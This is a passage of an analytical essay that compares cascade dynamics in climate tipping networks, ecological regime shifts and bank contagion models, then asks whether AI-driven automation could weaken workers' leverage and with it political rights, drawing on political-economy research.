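In October 2025, the University of Exeter published the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. Its summary, Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, covers 20 interactions, most of them destabilising. The Atlantic circulation is involved in nine of the 20 (45%), which supports the mediating role it had in the simulations. However, the signs of some of the circulation's links now look different.

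Fang and colleagues describe the usual scenario for a climate cascade, in which melting Arctic sea ice freshens the North Atlantic and weakens the overturning circulation. Less rain then falls over South America, so the Amazon dies back, and the carbon it releases warms the planet and threatens West Antarctica. The link between the ocean and the forest is the most disputed.

A weaker circulation shifts the tropical rain belt south, which harms the northern Amazon but can bring more rain to the southern Amazon. Akabane and colleagues (2024) found that northern forests become more vulnerable. Högner and colleagues (2025) found a stabilising causal pathway from the circulation to the southern Amazon, and the University of Exeter report also lists that link as potentially stabilising. The direction of the Amazon link was treated as uncertain in the 2021 network. It now seems that the link needs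 a separate sign for each region, because the same ocean collapse could push the northern forest towards its threshold and the southern forest away from it.

The 2021 network also left open whether West Antarctic ice loss would stabilise or destabilise the overturning circulation (AMOC). Sinet and colleagues have since reported, in *Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience*, that it does affect the circulation, and according to the Exeter report the effect may be stabilising. In the earlier illustration, Greenland's loss added 0.20 to the pressure on the circulation and cut its threshold from 4 °C to 1.9 °C. If West Antarctica's loss reduced that pressure by 0.10, the threshold would be about 3.0 °C, and the circulation would survive 2 °C of warming if both ice sheets tipped, but not if only Greenland's did.

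The link from Greenland to the circulation matters most for the simulated cascades, and researchers now disagree about it. Mehling and colleagues report that Greenland meltwater has a limited impact on how abrupt and how reversible future changes in the circulation would be. Pöppelmeier and Stocker go further and report that the ice sheet and the circulation stabilise each other, which they attribute to the two systems' different responses while warming is under way. The 2021 runs could not have shown such an effect, because they held warming fixed until everything had settled. Similarly, a slow enough collapse of the ice never tipped the circulation in the earlier overshoot model.

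| Link | In the 2021 network | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland to Atlantic circulation | Destabilising | Disputed; possibly weak, or stabilising during warming |
| Atlantic circulation to Greenland | Stabilising | Still stabilising |
| West Antarctica to Atlantic circulation | Direction uncertain | Possibly stabilising |
| Atlantic circulation to Amazon | Direction uncertain | Destabilising in the north, possibly stabilising in the south |

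The general finding that most known interactions are destabilising still holds. Global Tipping Points describes another possible dangerous loop, in which thawing permafrost speeds the retreat of Arctic sea ice, which thaws more permafrost inland. But three of the four links in the table are weaker, more stabilising or more divided than usually assumed, and all four involve the element that every large cascade below 2 °C had to pass through. Repeating the 2021 experiment with these links would probably lower the 39%, although lower ice-sheet thresholds would tend to raise it.

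This happened in a field with satellites, ocean measurements, ice cores and known physics. The links Kulveit and colleagues describe between economy, politics and culture have had far less scrutiny, so there is at least as much reason to doubt their directions as their strengths.

### Shared drivers in ecology

In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, Rocha and colleagues (2018) examined the difference between causal links and common drivers for a much larger set of systems. They drew causal diagrams of 30 kinds of regime shift, the ecologists' term for an abrupt and lasting change in an ecosystem, and compared them in pairs.

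They looked for two kinds of causal connection. In a domino effect, one shift changes something that drives another. In a hidden feedback, joining two diagrams creates a loop that neither contains alone. Shared drivers were the control case. They found at least one plausible structural connection in 45% of the pairs.

That high share makes it hard to assume that ecological shifts are independent of one another, but it only counts arrows that connect in diagrams that don't show how strong each connection is. Strength matters a great deal in the climate simulations, where two or more elements tipped in either 39% or 5% of runs with the same links in place, depending on how strong those links were. A pair can also have both a shared driver and a causal link, as Greenland and the Atlantic circulation do.

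## Contagion among banks

Loans between banks have known amounts, unlike the arrows on a causal diagram. A bank that has lent €5 million to another bank can lose at most €5 million on that loan, and its accounts show whether it could bear the loss. Economists can therefore study cascades among banks using measurements of how much each bank has lent to the others and how much it could lose before failing, and compare the results with past crises.

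### How one failure causes another

A bank with assets of 100 might have 80 in mortgages and other assets outside the banking system and 20 in loans to other banks. If it owes 96 to depositors and other banks, the remaining 4 is its capital, the margin that absorbs losses until it is used up and the bank is insolvent. Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated banks with these proportions in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, and based the 4% on the accounts of large international institutions.

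Suppose the bank has lent equal amounts to four others, and a fraud ruins one of them. If creditors get nothing back, the bank loses 5, which is more than its capital, so it fails too. It can't repay what it has borrowed, so its own creditors take a loss. *Resilience to contagion in financial networks* (Amini, Cont and Minca, 2011) defines a default cascade in rounds like these. In each round, a bank fails if it can't bear its total losses on the banks that have failed so far. With n banks, the cascade ends after at most n − 1 rounds.

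If a bank has lent a total of A in equal loans to k borrowers, one failure costs it A/k. With capital K, it fails as well if

A/k ≥ K, or equivalently k ≤ A/K

Here A/K is 20/4 = 5, so a bank with five or fewer borrowers fails if any one of them fails. Gai and Kapadia call such a bank vulnerable. A bank with six borrowers loses 3.3 if one fails, so it survives.

The condition assumes that creditors recover nothing. If they recovered half of each loan, only banks with one or two borrowers would be vulnerable. Amini and colleagues consider zero recovery the most realistic assumption for the short term, because claims on a failed bank can stay frozen for months while its assets are sold. Gai and Kapadia also tried partial recovery, which made contagion less likely but didn't change the overall pattern.

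### Why more links both spread and dilute a loss

Equivalently, a bank fails once at least a fifth of its borrowers have failed. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, had already studied this kind of rule for people. Each person in his model switches to a new behaviour once a threshold fraction of their neighbours have, and never switches back. He proposed the model as a common explanation for fads, social movements and failures in power grids. Kobayashi (2013), in *A model of financial contagion with variable asset returns may be replaced*, showed that Watts's rule reproduces the size and frequency of cascades in a balance-sheet model if each bank's threshold is its capital divided by its interbank assets.

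Each new link in the tipping networks of Krönke and colleagues added a push of the same size. Here a bank divides a fixed total of 20 among its borrowers, so each new loan makes the others smaller.

For the random networks that Gai and Kapadia simulated, their condition for widespread contagion depends on how many further failures to expect from one failure. Banks in these networks have an average of z borrowers and z creditors. A failing bank's creditor is vulnerable if it has at most four other borrowers. Multiplying z by the chance that a creditor is vulnerable gives the expected number of further failures.

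| Average number of borrowers, z | Chance that a creditor is vulnerable | Further failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A chain of failures dies out if each failure causes, on average, fewer than one more. This average is above 1 only when z is between about 1.0 and 7.5, a range called the contagion window. Below the window, nearly every bank is vulnerable, but a failed bank has too few creditors to keep the chain going. A failed bank has many creditors above the window, but almost all of them can bear the loss.

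Gai and Kapadia's simulations agree closely with this. For each value of z, they generated 1,000 networks of 1,000 banks, wiped out the outside assets of one random bank in each, and counted it as contagion when more than 5% of the banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 0.8, with z between 3 and 4. Contagion was still possible when z was slightly above 7.5, because the window is a little wider in a finite network.

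Watts found a similar window for people with a threshold of 0.18, who also switch after one neighbour does if they have five neighbours or fewer. In networks of 1,000 people, the window ran from about z = 1.05 to z = 6.14. The upper edge is lower than for banks because his links carry influence in both directions. The people who are easiest to tip have few neighbours and so can influence few others, whereas a bank with few borrowers can still have many creditors.

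The window has an upper edge only because of dilution. Gai and Kapadia accept that a bank with more borrowers probably lends more in total. If its total lending grows more slowly than the number of borrowers, each loan still shrinks, and the window widens but keeps its upper edge. If total lending grows faster than the number of borrowers, every additional link makes contagion more likely, but they think such fast growth in lending is implausible for banks.

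### The robust yet fragile region

Near the upper edge, in Gai and Kapadia's runs with z above 8, contagion never occurred more than five times in 1,000 draws, but whenever it did, every bank in the network failed.

Contagion can become total because a bank that survives one failure may not survive several. A bank with ten borrowers loses 2 when one of them fails and another 2 when a second fails, which uses up its capital. A bank with twenty borrowers fails when four of them have failed. A cascade can start only in a connected group of vulnerable banks, and vulnerable banks are scarce when z is high. If the first failure hits such a group, enough banks fail to bring down others that could have survived a single failure. The many links that diluted the first loss now expose each survivor to several failed banks at once.

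Each run began with the same shock, a fraud at one bank. Whether the damage ended there or destroyed the system depended on which bank was hit and who had lent to whom. A regulator who had seen the system survive a hundred such frauds would have learned little about whether it would survive the next. Gai and Kapadia gave this warning in March 2008. In the 2010 version, *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), they applied it to the shocks that the financial system had withstood before 2007.

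Watts found that cascade sizes at the lower edge follow a power law. Cascades of at least 100 times a given size are about a tenth as common as cascades of at least that size, so medium-sized ones are frequent enough to give some warning of large ones. At the upper edge, he recorded many tiny cascades and, in 1,000 trials, one that spread through the whole network. The small cascades alone would have suggested that large ones were practically impossible.

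Krönke and colleagues also found that cascades were either tiny or nearly complete in networks whose elements all had the same margin. Gai and Kapadia's banks likewise all have the same capital. Varying that capital might make the banks less safe. When Watts let thresholds vary around the same average, the window widened, because some well-connected members then had low thresholds and could pass a cascade on. Varying the number of links made networks less vulnerable to a random shock but more vulnerable to one that hit the best-connected members.

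Real interbank networks have a few highly connected banks and many with few links. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, reviews simulations of such networks. They withstand the failure of a random bank better than uniform networks do, but are more vulnerable to the failure of a highly connected bank. He also reports that clustering makes large cascades more likely in the threshold model. The same result holds for tipping networks, although the two models' equations have little else in common.

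A common driver can move the edges of the window. Suppose a fall in house prices reduces the value of every bank's outside assets by 2.5%. Each bank loses 2, half its capital, and its threshold drops from 0.20 to 0.10. Banks with up to ten borrowers are now vulnerable, and the upper edge of the window moves from about 7.5 to about 15. Gai and Kapadia cite a finding that banks in real financial systems have about 15 links each, and infer from the rarity of contagious crises that those systems sit near or above the upper edge. On these numbers, a modest loss shared by every bank would bring such a system to the edge of the window without causing any bank to fail.

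### Dense links absorb small shocks and pass on large ones

In the models so far, the creditors of a failed bank lose the whole loan, whatever the size of the original shock. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015), the loss depends on the size of the shock. A bank that can't pay everyone first pays its senior creditors, such as depositors, workers and the tax authority, and then divides what is left among the banks that lent to it.

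Five banks with the balance sheet above are enough to show the effect. Each has lent 20 to the others, and owes 20 to them and 76 to depositors. These loans could be arranged in several ways. In a complete network, each bank lends 5 to each of the other four. In a ring, each lends 20 to the next. The banks could also form two separate groups, a pair and a ring of three.

Suppose one bank loses 18 on its mortgages. Its capital covers 4 and its bank creditors lose the other 14. In the complete network, each creditor loses 3.5 and survives. In the ring, one creditor loses the whole 14, fails, and passes on a loss of 10. The next two banks also fail, passing on 6 and then 2, and the last bank survives. In the separate groups, only the other member of the pair fails.

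Now suppose the loss is 30. The bank can't even repay its depositors in full, so its bank creditors lose everything they lent.

| Network | Further failures after a loss of 18 | Further failures after a loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 4 |
| Ring | 3 | 4 |
| A pair and a separate ring of three | 1 | 1 |

As the shock grows, the complete network goes from safest to tied for worst. It withstands shocks below 20, the combined capital of the five banks, because all five share the loss. With a larger shock, sharing leaves every bank with a loss it can't absorb. The separate groups do better because most of the losses fall on the pair's own depositors.

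Acemoglu and colleagues studied networks in which every bank has the same total claims and liabilities. They proved that when shocks are small, the complete network is the least prone to contagion and the ring is the most prone. When shocks are large, networks whose parts have few claims on one another are much safer than densely connected ones. These results reconcile two views from earlier papers, that dense links protect a financial system and that they endanger it.

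The result depends on default being abrupt. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast it with networks of industries that supply one another, where a disturbance affects other industries roughly in proportion to its size. Dense links in those networks neither help nor harm the economy as a whole, which is affected instead by whether a few industries are much more central than the rest. Applying the banking result to a society therefore requires first showing that its domains respond abruptly.

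### The number of counterparties and the extent of dependence

A bank can be "more connected" by dealing with more counterparties or by depending on them more heavily. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (2014) calls the first diversification and the second integration. It finds that they affect cascades differently, and that the effect of each changes direction as it increases.

Dependence can be harder to see than a count of contracts suggests. An example in the *Online Appendix* by Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) has two organisations that each own half of the other. Let D₁ and D₂ be the value of the assets that each owns directly. Including its stake in the other, the first is worth V₁ = D₁ + ½V₂, and the second is worth V₂ = D₂ + ½V₁. Outside shareholders own the remaining half of the first organisation, and solving the two equations gives their half a value of

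⅔D₁ + ⅓D₂

The first organisation therefore depends on the second for a third of its outside value, even though it owns half of the second. If each owned a fifth of the other, each would depend on its own assets for five-sixths of its outside value and on the other's for one-sixth.

When two organisations own stakes in each other, greater integration makes each less sensitive to its own losses and more sensitive to the other's. Suppose either fails if its outside value falls by more than 22, and the first loses 30 of its direct assets. If each owns a fifth of the other, the first organisation's outside value falls by 25 and it fails, while the second's falls by 5 and it survives. If each owns half of the other, the first's outside value falls by only 20, so neither fails. If the first instead loses 75 of its direct assets, it fails at either level of integration. The second's outside value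 then falls by 12.5 with stakes of a fifth, which it survives, but by 25 with stakes of a half, so greater integration makes it fail too.

The original balance sheet also separates the number of borrowers, k, from the extent of dependence, A, which is the total that a bank has lent to other banks. Doubling A to 40 with the same capital makes banks with up to ten borrowers vulnerable. If A is less than 4, no bank can fail through its loans to others, even if it has lent everything to a single borrower. Kulveit and colleagues list the channels between domains but not their strength, which is like recording who has lent to whom without the amounts.

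### Contagion without direct links

One bank's failure can cause another to fail, even with no contract between them, if they own the same assets. The failed bank's assets are sold in a hurry, which lowers their price. The other bank then has to value its own holdings at the lower price, and the loss may exceed its capital. Economists call the hurried sale a fire sale and the shared holdings overlapping portfolios.

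Leverage, the ratio of risky assets to capital, determines how large a fall in price a bank can survive. A bank that invests only its own money can't fail this way, but the example bank has outside assets of 80 and capital of 4, a leverage of 20, so a fall of 5% wipes out its capital. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) describes a leverage of 30 as not uncommon in banking. At that leverage, a fall of 3.3% is enough.

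Caccioli and colleagues modelled a network of banks and assets, where each link shows that a bank owns an asset. Banks keep their portfolios unchanged until they fail, then sell everything. As the average bank spreads its money over more assets, the system enters a contagion window and later leaves it, as it does with loans. Portfolios overlap too little for losses to spread when banks hold very few assets, and a collapse in one asset's price barely affects any bank when they hold very many. Between these extremes, each bank's careful diversification creates the paths along which losses spread. They also found a critical level of leverage, below which the system is always stable, and a region where cascades are rare but bring down the whole system.

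Real banks often sell assets before they fail, to reduce their risk. This makes sense for one bank but can ruin a group of banks that all do it. In the version of the model that Caccioli describes in his review, these sales make the system less stable because each one pushes the price down and leaves the other banks with too much leverage, so they sell too. The faster the banks try to restore their target leverage, the less stable the system becomes.

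Fire sales also make banks more vulnerable to defaults on loans. Gai and Kapadia added a single shared asset to their model and assumed that its price falls by 10% when banks sell a tenth of the total stock. The failure of 24 banks out of 1,000 then lowers the price by 2.5% and costs every surviving bank half its capital. As a result, a single default can threaten banks with up to ten borrowers, where the limit had been five. By the time 49 banks have failed, the price has fallen by 5% and every remaining bank is insolvent, including those that never lent to anyone. The fall in price hurts everyone who owns the asset, whereas a default hurts only the failed bank's creditors, but both losses reduce the same capital.

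This is the form of bank contagion closest to the argument about AI and society. Workers' loss of leverage could weaken political institutions directly, and those institutions could also weaken because something many institutions rely on, such as tax revenue or public trust, has become scarcer. Measuring only the direct link would miss both the second effect and the way it makes the direct link more dangerous.

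### What real crises owed to each channel

Researchers have often run the loan model on actual or estimated loans between real banks. They remove one bank and count how many others fail as a result. Caccioli's review reports that this typically has little effect. Gai and Kapadia describe results that vary by country, with limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Direct default alone therefore seems a poor explanation of why one bank's failure alarms regulators.

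Caccioli considers two explanations. The first is that losses spread before anyone defaults. When a borrower is in trouble, its loans are worth less to the lender because repayment is less certain. A method called DebtRank assumes that if a borrower loses 10% of its capital, its creditors write down their loans to it by 10%. If all the example bank's borrowers lost 10% of their capital, the bank would write off 2 of its 20 in loans, which is half its own capital. In a network of such banks, every round would multiply the loss by five, so even the smallest disturbance would grow until banks failed. In the threshold model, the same disturbance has no effect. Real creditors presumably react somewhere between these extremes, and later versions of DebtRank amplify small losses much less. The contagiousness of a banking system depends heavily on how lenders respond to bad news about a bank that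 is still solvent, and this can't be read from their loan contracts.

Loss of confidence can also travel from lenders to borrowers. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails because it can't raise enough cash in time. Before it had to sell its assets, they may have been worth more than its debts.

The second explanation is that loans cause damage in combination with shared assets. Caccioli reports that, taken together, the empirical studies find more contagion from overlapping portfolios than from loans between banks. He and his co-authors tested both channels on the Austrian interbank network, assuming that the banks' outside assets were correlated to some degree. Neither channel caused large cascades alone, but the two together made the system unstable when the correlation was high enough. This result depends on a correlation that the researchers assumed and did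 not observe. Work with data on Mexican banks also found that treating the channels separately greatly underestimates the losses.

These are all stress tests, which show what would happen to a real network under a model's rules. Actual crises are harder to interpret. Amini and colleagues note that more than 370 of almost 8,000 American bank companies failed after 2007, compared with 30 in 2000 to 2004 and none in 2005 and 2006, and they say this was clearly an episode of large default contagion. The counts don't establish contagion, because a collapse in mortgage values could have ruined many banks separately even if none had owed another anything. Amini and colleagues themselves trace the first losses to mortgage-backed securities. The failures, just under 5% of all banks, would also fall short of the level at which Gai and Kapadia start to count a simulated episode as contagion, although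 a count of banks ignores their size.

One study in Caccioli's review comes closer to a test. It used a model of overlapping portfolios and the 2007 balance sheets of American commercial banks to predict which banks would fail between 2008 and 2011. Comparing the correct predictions with the false alarms showed that the network had some explanatory power. This is better evidence than a count of failures because it checks the model's predictions bank by bank. It still can't fully separate a fire sale from a common driver. If two banks hold the same mortgages and both fail, the price may have dropped because the first bank sold or because homeowners stopped paying, and the accounts would look the same either way.

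Caccioli and colleagues wrote in 2012 that many people believed common asset holdings had been the main problem in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The later evidence is consistent with that belief, but it doesn't show how much of the losses came from defaults, fire sales or panic. It does support the view that direct defaults were probably the weakest channel on their own, even though they were the easiest to measure and the first that researchers modelled. Studies of economy, politics and culture could make the same mistake if they concentrated on visible links such as campaign money and neglected pressures that the domains share.

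### Where the analogy with society breaks down

Both the lender and the borrower record the amount of a loan in their accounts. Even so, Gai and Kapadia remark that policymakers have little information about the true links between institutions, and many studies of real banking systems had to estimate them. No comparable record exists of how much a parliament has at stake in the bargaining power of workers. Without that figure and the parliament's equivalent of capital, neither A/K nor the limits of the contagion window can be calculated.

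Default also happens at a definite point, when a debtor misses a payment or its liabilities exceed its assets. The law then freezes claims on the debtor, which turns a gradual loss into an abrupt one for its creditors. Threshold models can therefore draw a sharp line between banks that have failed and banks that haven't. Democracies mostly lack such a line. A government can ignore one court ruling, then several, and continue to hold elections of declining quality. If each stage of political decline affects culture in proportion to its size, DebtRank is a better guide than the default models. The outcome then depends on whether each round of influence is larger or smaller than the last.

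Dilution may have no social counterpart either. A bank with 20 to lend must make each loan smaller if it wants more borrowers. But if culture begins to influence politics through a new channel, such as AI systems that advise voters, the older channels need not weaken. Society would then be in the case Gai and Kapadia thought implausible for banks, where every additional link adds to the danger.

The most serious difference is that a loan can only cause losses in these models, so a bank becomes safer by lending less to a shaky borrower, while a state's dependence on its workers' taxes may help to protect political rights. The protective version of the tipping equation represents this effect. If a government replaced most of its wage taxes with taxes on AI companies, a model adapted from banking would show a gain in stability, unless its builder had defined failure as the point at which the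 government stops answering to its citizens.

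## Does losing economic leverage make political rights easier to lose?

Workers' economic leverage may protect political rights in four ways. A state that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers content. Workers can strike, rulers need many people to carry out repression, and unions can organise citizens for purposes other than pay. AI could weaken all four protections, though probably not at the same time.

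In the protective version of the tipping equation, the political threshold is 0.485 when economic leverage is secure and 0.269 when it is completely lost. If each channel supplies a quarter of this effect, each failure lowers the threshold by about 0.054. Institutions under a pressure of 0.40 would then survive the first failure (threshold 0.431) and tip at the second (0.377), regardless of which channels failed.

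The equal weights are arbitrary, and the channels may depend on one another. A strike requires both workers whom the employer can't replace and an organisation to call the strike, so losing either could remove most of the protection they provide together.

### How each channel protects rights

In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani explains why strikes matter politically. Governments need revenue, which depends on a healthy economy, so they defer to the people who decide where to invest. Workers can disrupt the economy too, but only together, because their capacity to work is their only asset. If machines can cover for strikers, a strike reduces government revenue very little, and the threat of one no longer makes it risky to cancel an election. Workers would have lost what *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class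 Compromise* (Wright, 2000) calls structural power, which comes from their position in the economy, such as a job in a key industry.

Automation could also concentrate this power in a few hands. If automated firms all rely on the same power stations and data centres, the technicians who run them could stop more output than a million office workers can today. Their leverage would keep the political threshold high only if they were willing to strike for other people's rights.

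Workers can lose much of the leverage they get from paying taxes without a fiscal crisis. Suppose a state takes 30% of wages and 20% of all other income. When wages make up 60% of national income, the state collects 26% of national income, and 69% of its revenue comes from wages. If the wage share fell to 20%, the state would still collect 22% of national income, but only 27% of its revenue would come from wages. Its revenue would fall by only about 15%, but it would lose most of its financial reason to care whether people work.

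The rest of the revenue still has to come from someone. By Usmani's reasoning, the government would now depend on the owners of AI companies instead and defer more to them. Whether this offsets the loss depends on whether those owners want independent courts and fair elections. Sales taxes could also help by making the state depend on what people spend, but people without wages can spend only what someone gives them.

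Rulers who want to break up protests need police and soldiers who will obey, and a conscript may refuse to fire on his neighbours. Machines that watch or control crowds would reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. Information may matter as much as force. Johansen (2025), in *Unsurprising Protests?*, argues that autocratic governments learn from elections and similar institutions how large the opposition is and what it wants, which lets them withstand larger protests without making concessions. AI surveillance could give them the same information without an election. But a ruler with a small, highly technical security force depends heavily on its loyalty, and a few dozen engineers or officers may be able to disable the force.

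The last channel is organisation. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) points out that industrial workers can use unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties to coordinate a challenge to a dictatorship. If workplaces empty, these bodies lose members, dues and meeting places. Boston Review's *The Deep Structure of Democratic Crisis* describes a similar earlier change, in which a single conflict between owners and unionised workers gave way to many competing divisions. The article presents this shift, which it says technology has accelerated, as a challenge to democracy.

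Other organisations could take over some of the unions' work in defending political rights. Tunisia's National Dialogue Quartet, which won the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the country's democratic transition, was a cross-class coalition that included organised labour. Unions can also outlast the bargaining power that built them, so their defence of political rights may fail only years after strikes become less effective.

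### Wright's curve and the survival of unions

How long workers' organisations last depends partly on whether employers fight them. Wright calls the strength workers get from unions, parties and works councils associational power, and he proposes that its effect on employers follows a reversed-J curve. Employers do best when workers are disorganised, and at first they do worse as workers grow stronger. Beyond an intermediate level, further increases in workers' strength begin to benefit employers, but not enough to make up for all their losses.

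Wright attributes the shape to two effects. Workers' power hurts employers by limiting what they can decide alone, but it also helps them solve problems that no firm can solve by itself. For example, strong unions can support shared training systems, and workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology.

A formula with one term for each effect gives a similar curve. It is only an illustration, since Wright's argument is not a numerical one:

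I = 1 − P + bP²

Here *I* is how well employers do, *P* is workers' power on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the value of cooperation. With *b* = 0.8, *I* falls from 1 when *P* is 0 to 0.69 when *P* is 0.625, then recovers to 0.80 when *P* is 1. If employers always push for small changes in *P* that benefit them, they weaken unions further when *P* is below 0.625 and have reason to support them when it is above. Strong and weak unions can then both last under the same conditions, which a tipping model requires.

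If AI does much of the skilled work, employers gain less from training and cooperation. Once *b* falls below 0.5, a cut of just over a third, the rising part of the curve disappears and employers gain from weakening unions at every level of *P*. Strong unions would lose the support that helped sustain them, and a modest further change in technology could start a long decline.

Wright himself suggests part of this feedback, noting that if workers' power stops benefiting employers, this may contribute to its decline. But he doesn't develop the dynamics or test the curve systematically. The ridge also depends on employers considering only small changes. An employer who could see the whole curve might fight a costly battle to get from 0.80 back to 1. And the curve describes profits, so it is relevant to voting rights only through unions' effect on those rights.

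### Why elites concede rights, and when they might take them back

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain rights as a concession that elites make when the alternatives are worse. They set out to explain why Western countries extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, although this led to more redistribution from the rich to the poor. The argument rests on five premises:

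1. A rich elite controls the state, and giving poor people the vote would raise its taxes.
2. Poor people can threaten revolution, but only at some times, such as in a recession, when they have less to lose.
3. The elite can promise them a larger share, but it will want to break the promise once the danger has passed.
4. The vote makes the promise credible because it gives people power that outlasts the crisis.
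5. The elite extends the vote only if doing so costs it less than repression or revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) proposed that the threat of revolution forced elites to extend the franchise. They later issued a correction, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), which anyone relying on the original proofs should also read. In its background paper for that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls the difficulty with promises a commitment problem.

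A simplified example shows why a promise of redistribution can fail to prevent a revolt. Suppose redistribution would be worth 10 a year to the poor, they can threaten revolt in one year out of five, and a revolution would be worth a net 4 a year to them. The elite will keep its promise only in the years when the poor can threaten revolt, so the promise is worth an average of 2 a year and the poor would rather revolt. The vote is worth 10 every year, which is enough to prevent a revolt. But if the poor could threaten revolt every other year, the promise would be worth 5 a year, and the elite could prevent a revolt without giving up any power. On this reasoning, people with steady leverage may win benefits without gaining political rights.

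Usmani disagrees, arguing that poor people's influence comes from a lasting ability to disrupt the routines that the rich depend on for their wealth. He criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson, among others, for tracing it to the threat of an unexpected rebellion. The difference matters for AI because automation would directly remove the ability to disrupt production, but could either increase or reduce the threat of revolt. People who have lost their jobs have less to lose by revolting, but a revolt may also do less damage to the economy if their labor is no longer needed.

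In either account, elites are less likely to make concessions when repression is easier. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Democratization or repression?*, treat repression as the elite's alternative to democracy. Aidt and Franck, who studied Britain's Great Reform Act, add that a revolutionary threat need not lead elites to democratise pre-emptively if repression or another easier strategy is enough.

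The same reasoning applies to taking rights away. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy gives the elite an incentive to mount a coup because it redistributes income, and that very unequal societies may swing between democracy and dictatorship. Suppose majority rule costs the elite 10 a year in taxes, and ending it would cost them 12 a year in strikes, lost output and policing. The elite would lose money by ending democracy, so they keep it. If automation cuts the cost of ending it to 6, the elite gain from a coup. They also gain if that cost stays at 12 but voters without wages raise the elite's taxes to 14.

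Ansell and Samuels (2018) challenge the assumption that elites lose from democracy. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, they argue that democracy can serve elites' economic interests, and they find no support for the view that inequality undermines the quality of democracy. Owners of AI companies might value courts that protect their property from a ruler. If so, more inequality would not by itself increase the pressure on political rights.

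Elites who need workers may also be the most hostile to democracy. Usmani found that large landlords obstructed democratisation, often because they relied on coercive labour arrangements that democracy would have ended. *Landowners and Democracy* calls the hostility of labour-dependent landowners arguably the most robust finding in its field, and tests it with data going back to 1930. Elites who replace coerced workers with robots lose this reason to oppose democracy, so part of the link from labour to politics could be stabilising.

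Acemoglu and Robinson's argument is also compatible with hysteresis. Suppose workers' leverage is measured from 0 to 10. A dictatorship concedes the vote when leverage rises above 6, but an established democracy, with its courts, parties and habits, falls only when leverage drops below 3. At 5, a country keeps whichever system it already has. Studies of how countries became democracies can help estimate the upper value. The danger from AI depends on the lower value, which could be close to the upper one or far below it.

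### What workers did for democracy

Usmani tested his account with data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period. He measured workers' disruptive capacity as the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where labour movements have historically been strong. He reports that this share was a significant and powerful predictor of democratisation and, along with the decline of landlords, the most consistent explanation he found. He also found some evidence that education, democratic neighbours and inequality made democracy more likely.

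His replication files, which he posted as ausmani23, in *Democracy and the Class Struggle*, use annual data, take account of earlier levels of democracy and estimate long-run effects. The simplest regression of this type is

Dₜ = a + ρDₜ₋₁ + βLₜ₋₁

where *D* is the quality of democracy and *L* is the industrial share of employment. If *L* rises permanently by one point, *D* eventually rises by β/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95, for example, the long-run effect is 20 times the first year's. A later fall of one point in *L* removes the whole gain at the same gradual pace.

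A regression like this describes a smooth effect, with one long-run level of democracy for each level of *L*, so it assumes that losing industrial jobs undoes what gaining them did. A good fit over a period when industrial jobs and democracy were both mostly rising isn't evidence about what happens when those jobs decline. Usmani also ran separate models of transitions to democracy and of its consolidation. Those are closer to the question about AI, because a country can have enough leverage to win democracy but not enough to keep it.

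Rich countries have lost a large share of their industrial jobs since the 1970s, and most of them still hold competitive elections. If Usmani's effect worked equally in both directions, their democracies should have weakened more. Perhaps established democracies can lose a lot of this leverage without weakening much, or the effect takes decades to appear. Nurses, teachers and programmers may also have leverage that isn't measured by counting industrial workers. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, who helped establish the view that the organised working class was central to democratisation, offer a related caution in a retrospective in Democracy and Autocracy. They call their book of three decades ago "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age", though they maintain that some of its main arguments still hold.

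Dahlum and colleagues studied protest movements instead of employment. They recorded which social group dominated each major mass movement against a government in about 150 countries from 1900 to 2006, and whether democratisation followed. It was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than any other movements or no mass movement at all. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. *Who Revolts?* (2019) describes the result for industrial workers as very robust and the evidence for the urban middle classes as mixed. The link between industrial workers' movements and democratisation was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades, which suggests it was not limited to early industrialisation.

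Workers may choose to protest when a government is already about to fall. An economic crisis could also cause both the protest and the transition, by bringing workers onto the streets and splitting the army. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, reports tests that account for opposition campaigns not arising at random, and the result for industrial workers held up particularly well. Such tests make these alternative explanations less likely but can't rule them out.

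The study is about dictatorships, so even if its result were fully causal, it would imply only that a regime with no industrial workers to fear is less likely to become democratic. It would not show whether an existing democracy would fail. The study still suggests a reason for concern, because citizens who lost their rights after automation would be trying to win them back without the kind of movement that has succeeded most often.

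In *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes*, Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) examined cases where the people in power changed the regime themselves. Nonviolent mass movements were especially likely to precede changes towards democracy, while violent ones more often preceded changes that did not make the country more democratic, such as self-coups, in which leaders seize extra powers. If people who could no longer strike turned to riots instead, they might give a government an excuse to seize such powers. But in a country in crisis, riots and self-coups may have the same underlying cause.

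### Rights that elites gave for their own reasons

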